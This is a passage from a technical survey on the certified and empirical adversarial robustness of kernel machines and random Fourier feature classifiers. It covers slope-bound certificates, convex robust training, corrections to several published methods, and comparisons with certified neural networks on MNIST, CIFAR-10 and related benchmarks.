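The same paper proves a positive result for a neural tangent kernel model, here a linear approximation to training a network's hidden layer while its output weights stay fixed. With activations that are symmetric around zero, the model's sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the universal law. Large size does help this model, so the failure of random features is not a general property of wide models.

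### Are cosine features covered?

The theorem by Bombari and colleagues requires $\mathbb E[\phi'(\rho)]\ne0$. To check this for a Fourier feature, write its phase $w\cdot x$ as $\kappa\rho$, where $\kappa=\|x\|/\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the phase over random frequencies. The derivative of $\cos(\kappa t)$ is $-\kappa\sin(\kappa t)$, which averages to zero by symmetry. A model built only from cosines without phases is therefore not covered. For $\sin(\kappa t)$, the mean is

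$$\mathbb E[\kappa\cos(\kappa\rho)]=\kappa e^{-\kappa^2/2},$$

which is positive, so a model built only from sines is covered. Both functions meet the smoothness conditions.

Neither of these is the usual model. The theorem assumes one activation for all features, but the paired form mixes sines and cosines, and the cosine-with-phase form gives each feature a different activation, $\cos(\kappa t+b_i)$. The third step of the proof seems to depend on the average of the squared means, which equals $\kappa^2e^{-\kappa^2}/2$ for both forms because half of the paired features are sines and $\sin^2b_i$ averages to one half. Both forms would then have the same kind of sensitivity as the sine, but this is a heuristic extension, not a proof.

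The lower bound also depends on the square of that mean. For inputs of length 10 and a bandwidth of 5, $\kappa$ is 2 and the mean for the sine is 0.27. Halving the bandwidth raises $\kappa$ to 4 and reduces the mean to 0.0013. The bound is then so small that it is informative only for enormous $n$ and $d$. This does not show that a narrow kernel is more robust, because the bound is small only because the proof does not capture the kernel's sensitivity.

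Hassani and Javanmard's proof finds the worst perturbation in closed form by using the fact that the ReLU is flat on one side of zero and linear on the other, so it does not cover cosines. A similar approximation might work for cosines in high dimensions, where a small perturbation changes most phases very little, but this would need a proof. Sines and cosines do have the Hermite expansions that Dohmatob and Bietti use in their analysis, but sine features alone cannot fit the quadratic target, because they change sign when the input does and the target does not.

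### When more features make things worse

Hassani and Javanmard found that adding features can increase the error under attack even when the model is trained against the same attack. They plotted the error against the ratio of features to training points. Without an adversary, the error was lowest with infinitely many features. In one of their settings, with a perturbation of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training points per input coordinate, the error rose with the ratio over the entire range. With noiseless labels, three training points per coordinate and perturbations up to 0.5, the best model had more features than training points, but adding still more increased the error. Simulations with 100 coordinates and 300 training points agreed closely with the theory.

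For perturbations of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model did worse than a model that always outputs zero, whatever the number of features. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but much of it follows from the target function, so it is weaker evidence against random features than it first appears. The true function is linear with slope 1, so a perturbation of size 1 moves the output by 1, which is the output's standard deviation over the data. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the true function has an expected squared error of 2.6 under this attack, compared with 1.5 for the zero function.

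Dohmatob and Bietti studied a trade-off that exists even with unlimited data, where label noise has no effect on the trained model. Their clearest formula is for a fully trained network with quadratic activations. In the limit, the ratio of the network's mean squared gradient to that of the target function and the ratio of its test error to that of the zero function add up to 1. A network too narrow to learn the whole target is smoother than the target because it has missed part of it. They also report trade-offs for random features, which they attribute to a mismatch between the target function and the distribution of the random weights.

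A classifier's gradient alone does not measure its robustness, because multiplying the score by 10 also multiplies the gradient by 10 without changing any decision. This matters less in regression, where the labels fix the scale.

Analyses of classification losses suggest that the regression results may not carry over to classifiers. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied linear classifiers on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, for losses such as the logistic and hinge losses. With Euclidean perturbations, adversarial training left accuracy on unaltered inputs unchanged if a linear boundary could separate the training data with enough room for the perturbations, and improved it otherwise. With maximum-norm perturbations, it reduced that accuracy in the separable case. In the non-separable case, accuracy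 first rose and then fell as the assumed adversary grew stronger. The outcome depends this much on the norm and the separability of the data even for a linear model, so a regression theorem about ReLU features is weak evidence about a cosine classifier. The classification experiments by Yadav and colleagues, in which robustness usually rose with the number of features, therefore do not contradict Hassani and Javanmard.

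## Training a model so that its certificate is larger

Once the frequencies of a random Fourier feature classifier are fixed, its score is linear in the weights. Training can therefore include a bound on the score's slope in the loss and still find the best weights, because the resulting problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one.

### Building the slope bound into the loss

The score is $f(x)=v\cdot z(x)+b$, where $z$ is the paired feature map, $v$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is an intercept. Let $L(v)$ be one of the three slope bounds. For a training point $x_i$ with label $y_i=\pm1$, the signed score $y_if(x)$ is positive when the decision is correct. It is at least $y_if(x_i)-rL(v)$ at every $x$ within distance $r$ of $x_i$.

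Support vector machines use the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y_if(x_i))$, which is zero once the signed score reaches 1. Replacing the signed score with its guaranteed minimum gives

$$J(v,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1-y_if(x_i)+r\,L(v)\big).$$

The signed score is linear in $v$ and $b$, and each slope bound is convex because it is a norm of the weights. Adding these terms, taking the larger of the result and zero, and averaging all preserve convexity. The same argument works for the logistic loss and any other convex loss that falls as the margin grows. With several classes, it applies to the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of each other class.

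Each training point that the slope bound does not certify at radius $r$ adds at least 1 to the sum, so $J$ is an upper bound on the share of uncertified training points. If $J$ is 0.2, the model classifies at least 80% of the training points correctly with a certified radius of $r$. This bound does not cover new inputs, which must be certified individually.

The procedure is short:

1. Draw the frequencies, fix them and compute $\kappa=\|W\|/\sqrt D$, so that $L(v)=\kappa\|v\|$ is a valid slope bound.
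2. Compute the features of all training points.
3. Minimise $J$ for several training radii $r$.
4. Compute the certified accuracy of each model on a validation set, at the radius the application requires, and keep the best model.
5. Certify the test inputs with the tightest available method.

Each gradient step takes about as much computation as in ordinary linear training. The solver need not reach the exact minimum, because the final certificates depend only on the weights it returns.

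Training to minimise the slope bound can enlarge the certificate without moving the decision boundary nearest to the training points. Suppose a classifier has one input coordinate and two waves, $\sin x$ and $\sin 3x$, and its training points are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, with labels $-1$ and $1$. The shortest weight vector that gives both points a signed score of 1 is $(0.391, 0.814)$. Its term-by-term slope bound is 2.83, which certifies a radius of 0.353. Minimising the slope bound instead puts all the weight on $\sin x$ and certifies 0.479. In both models the nearest sign change is at zero, 0.5 from each training point.

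For a neural network, the same training problem is not convex, because training also changes the frequencies or hidden weights. For example, $\cos(3x)$ and $\cos(-3x)$ are the same function, but averaging their frequencies gives $\cos(0)$, a constant. The model halfway between two equally good models can therefore have a higher loss than either. The slope is also harder to handle. van Waarde and Sepulchre note that the semidefinite programs used to train networks with a given Lipschitz constant are practical only for small networks.

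Convexity guarantees that training can find the best weights only for the chosen bound and the sampled frequencies. If the bound is loose, training may lose accuracy by reducing a slope that the classifier never reaches near the data.

### Training with tighter bounds

For fixed frequencies, even the exact worst-case score is concave in the weights, since it is a minimum of linear functions. Exact robust training would therefore be convex too. The obstacle is computing that minimum at every training point.

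Any lower bound that is concave in the weights can replace it. The gradient-and-curvature certificate qualifies:

$$y_if(x_i)-r\|\nabla f(x_i)\|-\frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(W^\top\mathrm{diag}(|a|)\,W\big).$$

Here $a$ holds the amplitudes of the waves. The gradient at a training point is linear in the weights, so its length is convex in them, and the eigenvalue is convex too. This bound had the largest estimated radius for the image-sized model, so it is the more promising choice there. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty also reduces slopes at the training points, but the curvature term extends the bound from those points to the whole ball. The interval bound is also concave in the weights.

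The minimum of several convex functions is usually not convex, so one cannot simply train with whichever slope bound is smallest. The family of bounds with free numbers $t_i$ is an exception. Its best member equals

$$\min_{t>0}\ \frac12\Big(\sum_i t_i+\lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{t_i}\,w_iw_i^\top\Big)\Big),$$

which is convex in the amplitudes because the expression in brackets is convex in $a$ and $t$ together. Training the weights and the $t_i$ jointly is a semidefinite program, so it suits models with at most a few hundred waves.

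There seem to be no published certified accuracies for random Fourier feature classifiers trained in any of these ways.

### Choosing the radius, bandwidth and frequencies

If the training radius is too large, the best weights are all zero. For $L(v)=\kappa\|v\|$ and two classes of equal size, one can compute the limit before training. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average feature vectors of the classes. For small weights every hinge term is positive, so

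$$J=1-\tfrac12\,v\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)+r\kappa\|v\|.$$

When $r\ge\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|/(2\kappa)$, zero minimizes this expression, because the expression is convex and no small step away from zero reduces it. In the two-wave example, which uses the term-by-term bound, the corresponding limit on $r$ is 0.479. The loss can reach zero below that radius, but the optimal classifier is constant above it.

Because the slope bound is loose, training radii smaller than the radius the application requires are worth trying. A tighter certificate may then reach the required radius without the loss of accuracy that a larger training radius would cause.

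A wider bandwidth reduces the slope per unit of weight, but it also makes differently labelled points look more alike. Suppose that the training set consists of two points with opposite labels, a distance $t$ apart. With the exact Gaussian kernel, the best radius that the RKHS-norm slope bound can certify at each point is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{2-2e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This is $0.18t$ for a bandwidth of $t/4$ and $0.44t$ for a bandwidth of $t$, and it approaches the ideal value of $0.5t$ as the bandwidth grows. On real data, a very wide kernel can represent a detailed boundary only with large weights that nearly cancel, and these weights increase the norm again. The bandwidth therefore has to be chosen by certified accuracy on validation data.

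Using more frequencies lowers $\kappa$ and makes more waves available for training. The term-by-term bound is a weighted 1-norm, so minimising it tends to set many weights exactly to zero, starting with those of fast waves that contribute little to the margin. Deleting the corresponding rows of $W$ never increases its spectral norm. Using the labels to select frequencies does not invalidate a certificate, because the certificate concerns only the finished model.

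One can also learn the frequencies, but the training problem is then no longer convex. In *End-to-end Kernel Learning via Generative Random Fourier Features*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a small network that turns random noise into frequencies, together with a linear classifier on the resulting features. They attribute a gain in robustness to repeatedly drawing new frequencies, and support this claim by testing the model against attacks. Redrawing the frequencies is a heuristic defence, and a certificate for such a model requires fixed frequencies.

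The solution also depends on the norm of the perturbation. For Euclidean perturbations, $\kappa\|v\|$ spreads the weight over many waves, while the term-by-term bound for the maximum norm multiplies each amplitude by $\|w_i\|_1$ and favours few waves. With image-sized inputs, training for a Euclidean ball $\sqrt d$ times as large usually works better, for the same reason that converting a Euclidean certificate did.

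### Regularisation and flat models

Stronger regularisation does not enlarge a certificate merely by making the weights smaller, because the score and its slope shrink together. For example, kernel ridge regression on $n$ widely separated points with labels $\pm1$ gives scores of magnitude $1/(1+\gamma)$ at the training points and an RKHS norm of $\sqrt n/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the regularisation strength. The ratio of score magnitude to norm is $1/\sqrt n$ for every $\gamma$. Regularisation helps only if it changes the relative sizes of the weights, for instance by removing high-frequency features that fit label noise.

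Strong regularisation is riskier when the intercept is not penalised. As the other weights shrink, the intercept determines more of the decisions, until the model assigns every input to one class. This constant classifier has an infinite certified radius, and on a balanced two-class problem its certified accuracy is 50% at every radius.

A model is becoming flat if its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls towards the share of the largest class while its certified accuracy hardly changes with the radius. Other signs are a hinge loss near 1 and predictions that mostly fall in one class. The average certified radius can hide the problem, because a few enormous radii or a constant classifier can make the average large.

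### Lipschitz constraints for exact kernel machines

Cranko and colleagues train exact kernel machines under a limit on their Lipschitz constant. Their bound treats each partial derivative $g_j=\partial f/\partial x_j$ as a function in the RKHS. If $k(x,x)=1$, the value $g_j(x)$ is the inner product of $g_j$ with the unit vector $k(x,\cdot)$. Replacing this vector with the worst unit vector in the whole space gives

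$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\lambda_{\max}(G^\top G),\qquad (G^\top G)_{ij}=\langle g_i,g_j\rangle.$$

The derivatives are linear in the kernel coefficients, so limiting this eigenvalue is a convex constraint. It is the kernel counterpart of the row-scaled bound $\sqrt D\,\|\mathrm{diag}(a)W\|$, which the formula gives exactly for paired random features.

Cranko and colleagues approximate the matrix with the Nyström method, which represents functions by their values at sampled points. In general, the number of samples needed may grow exponentially with the input dimension. They avoid this growth for products of one-dimensional kernels. The one-dimensional kernel must satisfy $k_0(x,x)=1$, its derivatives must belong to its RKHS, and a limited number of bounded eigenfunctions must capture nearly all of the kernel and its derivative. Gaussian and periodic kernels meet these conditions. The Laplacian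 kernel is also a product, but its sharp peak puts the derivative outside the RKHS.

Under these conditions, about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples suffice for an error of $\epsilon$ in the squared slope bound, with high probability and almost regardless of the number of inputs. The approximation replaces each derivative with a projection, which can only shorten it. An inaccurate approximation therefore makes the slope bound too small, which could make the certificate invalid.

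For the Gaussian kernel the approximation is unnecessary. Moving the input has the same effect on a shift-invariant kernel as moving the training point the opposite way, so the inner products are second derivatives of the kernel:

$$(G^\top G)_{ij}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{a,b}\alpha_a\alpha_b\Big(\delta_{ij}-\frac{(x_a-x_b)_i(x_a-x_b)_j}{\sigma^2}\Big)k(x_a,x_b),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. This turns the method into a deterministic certificate with no sampling error.

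Cranko and colleagues found this bound much tighter than the RKHS-norm bound in their test on random Gaussian kernel classifiers, but that advantage may disappear once the RKHS-norm bound includes the correct factor of $1/\sigma$. With that factor and random coefficients of symmetric sign, the average square of their bound is at least as large as that of the RKHS-norm bound. In the earlier example with three bumps, their bound is 1.83 and the RKHS-norm bound is 1.72, while the true maximum slope is 0.97. Their bound does better when training has concentrated the function on slow waves.

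They also relate the constraint to adversarial training. The average loss plus $r$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the average worst-case loss at radius $r$. The bound also holds for an adversary who moves some points further than $r$, as long as the average distance is at most $r$. For the hinge loss, $J$ is a tighter upper bound when every point has the same radius, because it does not penalise the slope at points that already have enough margin.

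The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 512 features from a residual network, and the attack changed those features instead of the pixels. Cranko and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 100 for Euclidean attacks and 1,000 for maximum-norm attacks. The best bandwidths for the Gaussian kernel were between 1 and 2. The attacks took 100 gradient steps, with budgets from 1 to 6 in the Euclidean norm and 0.1 to 0.6 in the maximum norm.

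The Gaussian kernel machine kept higher accuracy under attack than two kinds of Parseval network, whose training keeps weight matrices close to orthonormal. A machine with a multi-layer kernel did only about as well as the weaker of the two Parseval networks. In a check that the attack worked, a Euclidean change of 8 was enough to get all ten sampled MNIST digits classified as any chosen class.

These are empirical results, not certified accuracies. With a Lipschitz constant of 100 for the vector of class scores, certifying a Euclidean radius of 1 requires a margin of 141. The training chose the Nyström points greedily, by searching for where the function is steepest. The high-probability theorem does not cover this greedy selection, and Cranko and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

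### Nonexpansive kernels

van Waarde and Sepulchre's method for kernel ridge regression is simpler and yields a certificate directly. Because the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz constant when the kernel is nonexpansive, one can train as usual, compute the norm from the closed form given earlier, and raise the regularisation strength $\gamma$ until the norm is at most the desired constant $\ell$. The norm always falls as $\gamma$ grows, so bisection works. Each trial requires solving only a system of linear equations.

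The choice of kernel matters because some kernels produce functions with no global Lipschitz constant. For example, the squared inner product $(u\cdot v)^2$ produces quadratic functions, which get steeper without limit. *Kernel-based models for system analysis* (2021), the companion paper with the proofs, shows that stable spline kernels, a common choice for modelling dynamical systems, are not nonexpansive. The kernel $(c+\|u-v\|^2)^{-q}$ is nonexpansive for positive $c$ and $q$ with $2q\le c^{q+1}$. Weighted sums of nonexpansive kernels are also nonexpansive if the weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The kernel of a paired random feature map is nonexpansive whenever $\|W\|\le\sqrt D$, and rescaling the inputs can always achieve this.

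van Waarde and Sepulchre demonstrated the method on the electrical current through potassium channels in a nerve cell. With $\gamma=4.441\times10^{-4}$, the bound on the Lipschitz constant was 0.9903. They needed a value below 1 so that an iterative simulation of the trained model would converge, and the model fitted the data closely, apart from a small misfit at high voltages.

In that application the outputs have physical units, so a Lipschitz constant is meaningful by itself. A classifier can reach any $\ell$ by shrinking all its scores, so values of $\gamma$ should be compared by the score divided by the norm or, better, by the certified accuracy.

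### Moving the adversary into feature space

The RKHS norm also has an interpretation as protection against an adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that training a regularised support vector machine is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. In the linear case, the adversary may move all the training points, but the lengths of the moves must add up to at most $c$. Moving a point by $c_i$ raises its hinge loss by at most $c_i\|w\|$, where $w$ is the weight vector. If the classes are not perfectly separable, spending the whole budget on one point with positive loss achieves the maximum, and the total loss becomes

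$$\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_if(x_i))+c\|w\|.$$

The norm penalty protects against perturbations whose total size is limited across the training set. A certificate must hold even if the adversary perturbs every input by the full radius, so the norm goes inside each hinge term, as in $J$. The equivalence concerns the training loss and does not certify new inputs.

With a kernel, the corresponding adversary adds a vector of length at most $\epsilon$ to the input's feature vector. The score is linear in feature space, so in the worst case the signed score falls by exactly $\epsilon\|f\|$. The original problem, in input space, has no such closed form.

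For a Gaussian kernel, a Euclidean change of length $r$ moves the feature vector by at most

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

so protection against the feature-space adversary implies protection against the input-space one. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, present a counterexample to a theorem by Xu and colleagues that relates the two kinds of robustness. The one-sided bound needed here does not depend on that theorem, because it follows directly from the kernel distance.

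The drawback is that most points in the feature-space ball do not correspond to any input. The adversary can move straight against the classifier's weight vector, even if no change to an image has that effect. If every input's feature vector has length 1, an adversary with a budget of $\epsilon\ge1$ can bring any score to zero. For the Gaussian kernel, the budget reaches 1 at an input radius of 1.18 bandwidths, the same limit as for the RKHS-norm certificate. Training a classifier without an intercept for a larger radius only produces zero weights.

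### Adversarial training of support vector machines with random features

*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) combines the feature-space adversary with random features. Each step of its algorithm, adv-SVM, draws a random training example and a random frequency, and updates the weights using only these. The algorithm stores the random seeds and recreates the frequencies from them when needed.

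The published objective mistakenly subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|$ inside the hinge loss, whereas the worst case requires adding it. With the minus sign, the adversary moves each point further onto its correct side, and the problem is no longer convex. The published update rule has the same sign error, so it shrinks the weights less than ordinary training would. If the experiments ran the algorithm as printed, the reported gains need another explanation.

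Wu and colleagues tested two-class problems with a Gaussian kernel and 1,024 random features. FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and PGD, a ten-step one, could change each colour value by up to $8/255$. The C&W attack searches for the smallest successful change, and ZOO uses only the classifier's outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for the version of adv-SVM with a constant step size.

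| Attack | CIFAR-10 cars and trucks, ordinary | Same, adv-SVM | MNIST 0 and 4, ordinary | Same, adv-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65 | 75.25 | 99.48 | 99.46 |
| FGSM | 65.10 | 73.95 | 98.82 | 99.45 |
| PGD | 63.32 | 65.95 | 97.82 | 99.16 |
| C&W | 47.30 | 50.55 | 89.42 | 95.00 |
| ZOO | 52.76 | 53.70 | 91.90 | 94.72 |

The large gain against FGSM on CIFAR-10 mostly disappears against PGD, which suggests that the one-step FGSM attack was too weak. Training took about 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly ten hours for an earlier adversarial method for linear support vector machines.

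As published, adv-SVM is a heuristic for robustness. With the correct sign, its loss would be an upper bound on the worst-case training loss of the exact kernel machine. For the sampled model, $\epsilon$ would also have to account for the random features, because with 1,024 frequencies and 3,072 colour values, the paired map can stretch distances about 2.7 times as much as the exact kernel does. Replacing $\epsilon$ with $r\kappa$ accounts for this stretching and recovers the convex objective $J$. The radius must also be in the right norm, since a change of $8/255$ in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74.

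### Feature-space training with squared loss

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the same idea to regression. If the adversary can move each feature vector by $\delta$, the worst squared error is

$$\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2.$$

This is an upper bound on the worst squared error over the corresponding ball of inputs, and its average over the training set is convex in $f$. Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work, but the bound already applies to labels of $\pm1$. If the expression in brackets is below 1, the score has the correct sign throughout the ball, so the average loss is again an upper bound on the share of uncertified training points.

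The algorithm repeatedly solves a weighted kernel ridge regression. After each solve, it updates the regularisation strength and gives example $i$ the weight $1+\delta\|f\|/|y_i-f(x_i)|$, so examples with small errors count more. A small constant keeps the weights finite when an error is zero. The algorithm usually converges in a few rounds, each taking time proportional to $n^3$.

The published conversion from $\delta$ to an input radius omits the square on $\delta$. For the Gaussian kernel, the correct radius is $\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(1-\delta^2/2)}$, as in the RKHS-norm certificate. With $\delta=0.1$ and the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$, this gives 0.071, while the published formula gives 0.226, which overstates the certified radius by a factor of about three.

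Ribeiro and colleagues prove that setting $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ gives good predictions on unaltered data without knowledge of the noise level, which ordinary kernel ridge regression needs for the same guarantee. For robustness, they recommend a fixed $\delta$, since the default radius shrinks as the dataset grows. The table shows their $R^2$ scores on the Abalone data, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from its measurements. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

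| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default $\delta$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, $\delta=0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space, maximum norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The attacks barely affect the model with $\delta=0.1$, but it has also lost a third of its score on unaltered data. Under the Euclidean attack it does worse than the model with $\delta=0.01$, so the extra flattening helps only against the stronger maximum-norm attack.

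The input-space method trains against perturbed inputs but barely improves on ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. This is plausible because the input-space method has to search for the worst perturbation at every step and may not find it. The comparison therefore reflects the two training procedures more than the best model each formulation allows. The robustness was also measured with attacks, which don't show how much of it could be certified.

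## How the guarantees compare with those for neural networks

Certified accuracies of 90% for a kernel machine and 60% for a neural network are not enough to tell which model is more robust, because the two figures may refer to different perturbations or one verifier may be looser than the other.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Guarantees are comparable only if they refer to the same test images, norm and radius. The radius also depends on how the software scales its inputs. Many network pipelines divide every pixel by the dataset's standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST, so a radius of 0.3 in those units is about 0.09 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Converting a Euclidean guarantee to the maximum norm shrinks the radius even more for ImageNet than for MNIST. For a 224 by 224 color image, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees a radius of only 1/388 in the maximum norm, or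 about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The models being compared should have similar clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), because a flatter model often gains robustness by losing accuracy. The comparison also depends on whether each percentage covers all test images or only those the model classifies correctly.

The tightness of the verifier is harder to equalise. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Some models are hard to deceive but cannot be proven robust, while a linear classifier's robustness can be certified exactly but may be tiny. A difference in certified accuracy between two models therefore reflects both properties.

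A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so attacking each model as well as certifying it helps to compare their robustness. Model A is more robust than model B on the test images if A's certified accuracy exceeds B's accuracy under attack. If the two models' ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which is more robust, however far apart the certified accuracies are.

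### Three families of certified network

The certificate for a Lipschitz-constrained network, like the simplest one for random features, is the margin divided by a bound on the slope. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. This bound is loose if the layers shrink most directions. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

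Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. To save time, they approximate the rotation with a short series, then remove the accumulated error at the end of each epoch. They also replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some features. They prove that, with circular padding, a convolution applied separately to each channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign.

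This design scales to between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. Hu and colleagues claim the best clean and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks achieved at Euclidean radius 1. Each guarantee is deterministic and requires one evaluation of the network.

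Random Fourier features can borrow the orthogonality. The paired feature map stretches space by the singular values of $W/\sqrt D$, which for 784 pixels and 5,000 frequencies range from about 0.6 to 1.4 divided by the bandwidth. Replacing the frequency matrix with

$$W'=\frac{\sqrt D}{\sigma}\,W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

makes all of them exactly $1/\sigma$. This needs at least as many frequencies as input coordinates, and one has to do it before fitting the weights. It slightly changes the kernel that the features approximate, but the certificate depends only on the matrix actually in use. For the same score and the same length of the weight vector, the slope certificate grows by about 40%.

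The second family trains networks with bound propagation. During training, the software encloses each image in a box, propagates the box through the layers using interval arithmetic or linear bounds, and computes the loss from the worst scores the bounds allow. The network learns weights that both classify correctly and keep the bounds tight. The guarantee is deterministic and usually covers perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Ranzato and Zanella suggest adapting this approach to support vector machines. With fixed random features, training with interval bounds is a convex problem.

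Neural networks almost always need some kind of robust training before they are verified. Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against attacks because formal verification works only for much smaller perturbations without robust training.

Randomized smoothing, the third family, works with any network. Cohen and colleagues scaled it to ImageNet in 2019, and Salman and colleagues improved on their results the same year. Brau and colleagues consider its probabilistic guarantee and heavy computation serious obstacles to using it.

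Kernel classifiers are less accurate than neural networks on complicated images even before certification. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary random-feature support vector machine distinguished CIFAR-10 cars from trucks with only 75.65% accuracy, and certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Memory is another obstacle. With four frequencies per input coordinate, the frequency matrix for ImageNet would take about 360 gigabytes in single precision, while two billion network parameters take 8 gigabytes.

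### SAVer against DeepPoly

Ranzato and Zanella directly compared support vector machines verified by SAVer with two neural networks verified by DeepPoly, a tool that bounds each layer with linear functions. They used the first 100 test images of MNIST and measured perturbations in the maximum norm. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each tool proved stable.

| Perturbation per pixel | Gaussian kernel, SAVer | Degree-9 polynomial, SAVer | Adversarially trained sigmoid network, DeepPoly | Ordinarily trained network, DeepPoly |
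|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.015 | 100 | 98.9 | 97 | 75 |
| 0.020 | 100 | 97.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 97.8 | 92 | 25 |
| 0.030 | 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 10 |

The result is more striking because the kernel machines had no adversarial training. But the network figures are approximate, since Ranzato and Zanella read them off charts, and the perturbations are small.

A bigger problem is that newer verifiers outperform DeepPoly. The next table gives results from Shi and colleagues for four other sigmoid networks, again on the first 100 MNIST test images. Misclassified images count as failures, so the counts are certified accuracies on that small sample. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no adversarial example.

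| Sigmoid network | Perturbation | DeepPoly | GenBaB | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 0.015 | 30 | 71 | 93 |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 0.012 | 43 | 83 | 99 |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 0.015 | 38 | 62 | 92 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.014 | 30 | 92 | 97 |

For the convolutional network, DeepPoly certified 30 images, while GenBaB certified 92. A low DeepPoly score is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, and the 10% in the first table may be due more to the verifier than to the network.

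How the network is trained matters just as much. At 0.015, DeepPoly certified 97% of the correctly classified images for the adversarially trained sigmoid network in the first table, but only 30 of 100 images for the first network in the second table.

Comparing the kernel machines with the second table requires converting their percentages to counts. The polynomial machine's percentages are consistent only with 90 to 92 correctly classified images, so it was correct and provably stable on 89 to 91 of the 100 images at 0.015. That is well above the 71 that GenBaB verified for the first network but below the 93 that survived the attack, so it is unclear which of the two models is more robust. The polynomial machine's count is about level with the convolutional network's 92.

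The Gaussian machine is provably more robust than that first network if it classified at least 94 of the 100 images correctly. This is plausible because its error rate on the full test set is about 3%, but the polynomial machine has a similar error rate and evidently got fewer than 94 right.

### Attacking kernel machines and networks

Yadav and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using attacks instead of certificates. They tested mainly on small greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits like those in MNIST). They also ran limited tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and three tabular datasets.

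The experiments compared neural networks with exact kernel machines using squared, hinge and logistic loss, random feature classifiers, and recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that repeatedly change their distance measure to emphasise the input directions in which the score varies most. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and some had adversarial training. Within each family, the model with the best clean validation accuracy was selected for the attacks, without regard to robustness.

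Yadav and colleagues attacked each image with both a 100-step gradient attack and AutoPGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Perturbations went up to 55/255 in the maximum norm, and up to 6 in the Euclidean norm in the ten-class tests. They also tested all 45 pairs of classes on each of the three main datasets.

Kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the perturbations grew. In one Fashion-MNIST comparison, a kernel machine with logistic loss was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network at a perturbation of 20/255. On KMNIST at 40/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected one. Those networks had been trained against perturbations of only 16/255, well below the size tested.

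Clean accuracy was lower with the logistic loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Fashion-MNIST, first without an attack and then under attacks of size up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates slopes from the classifier's outputs at pairs of nearby points.

| Model | Clean | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 82.9 |
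| Gaussian random features (50,000, logistic loss) | 89.7 | 42.9 | 49.2 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 77.3 |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 77.9 |
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 87.0 | 72.3 | 78.5 |

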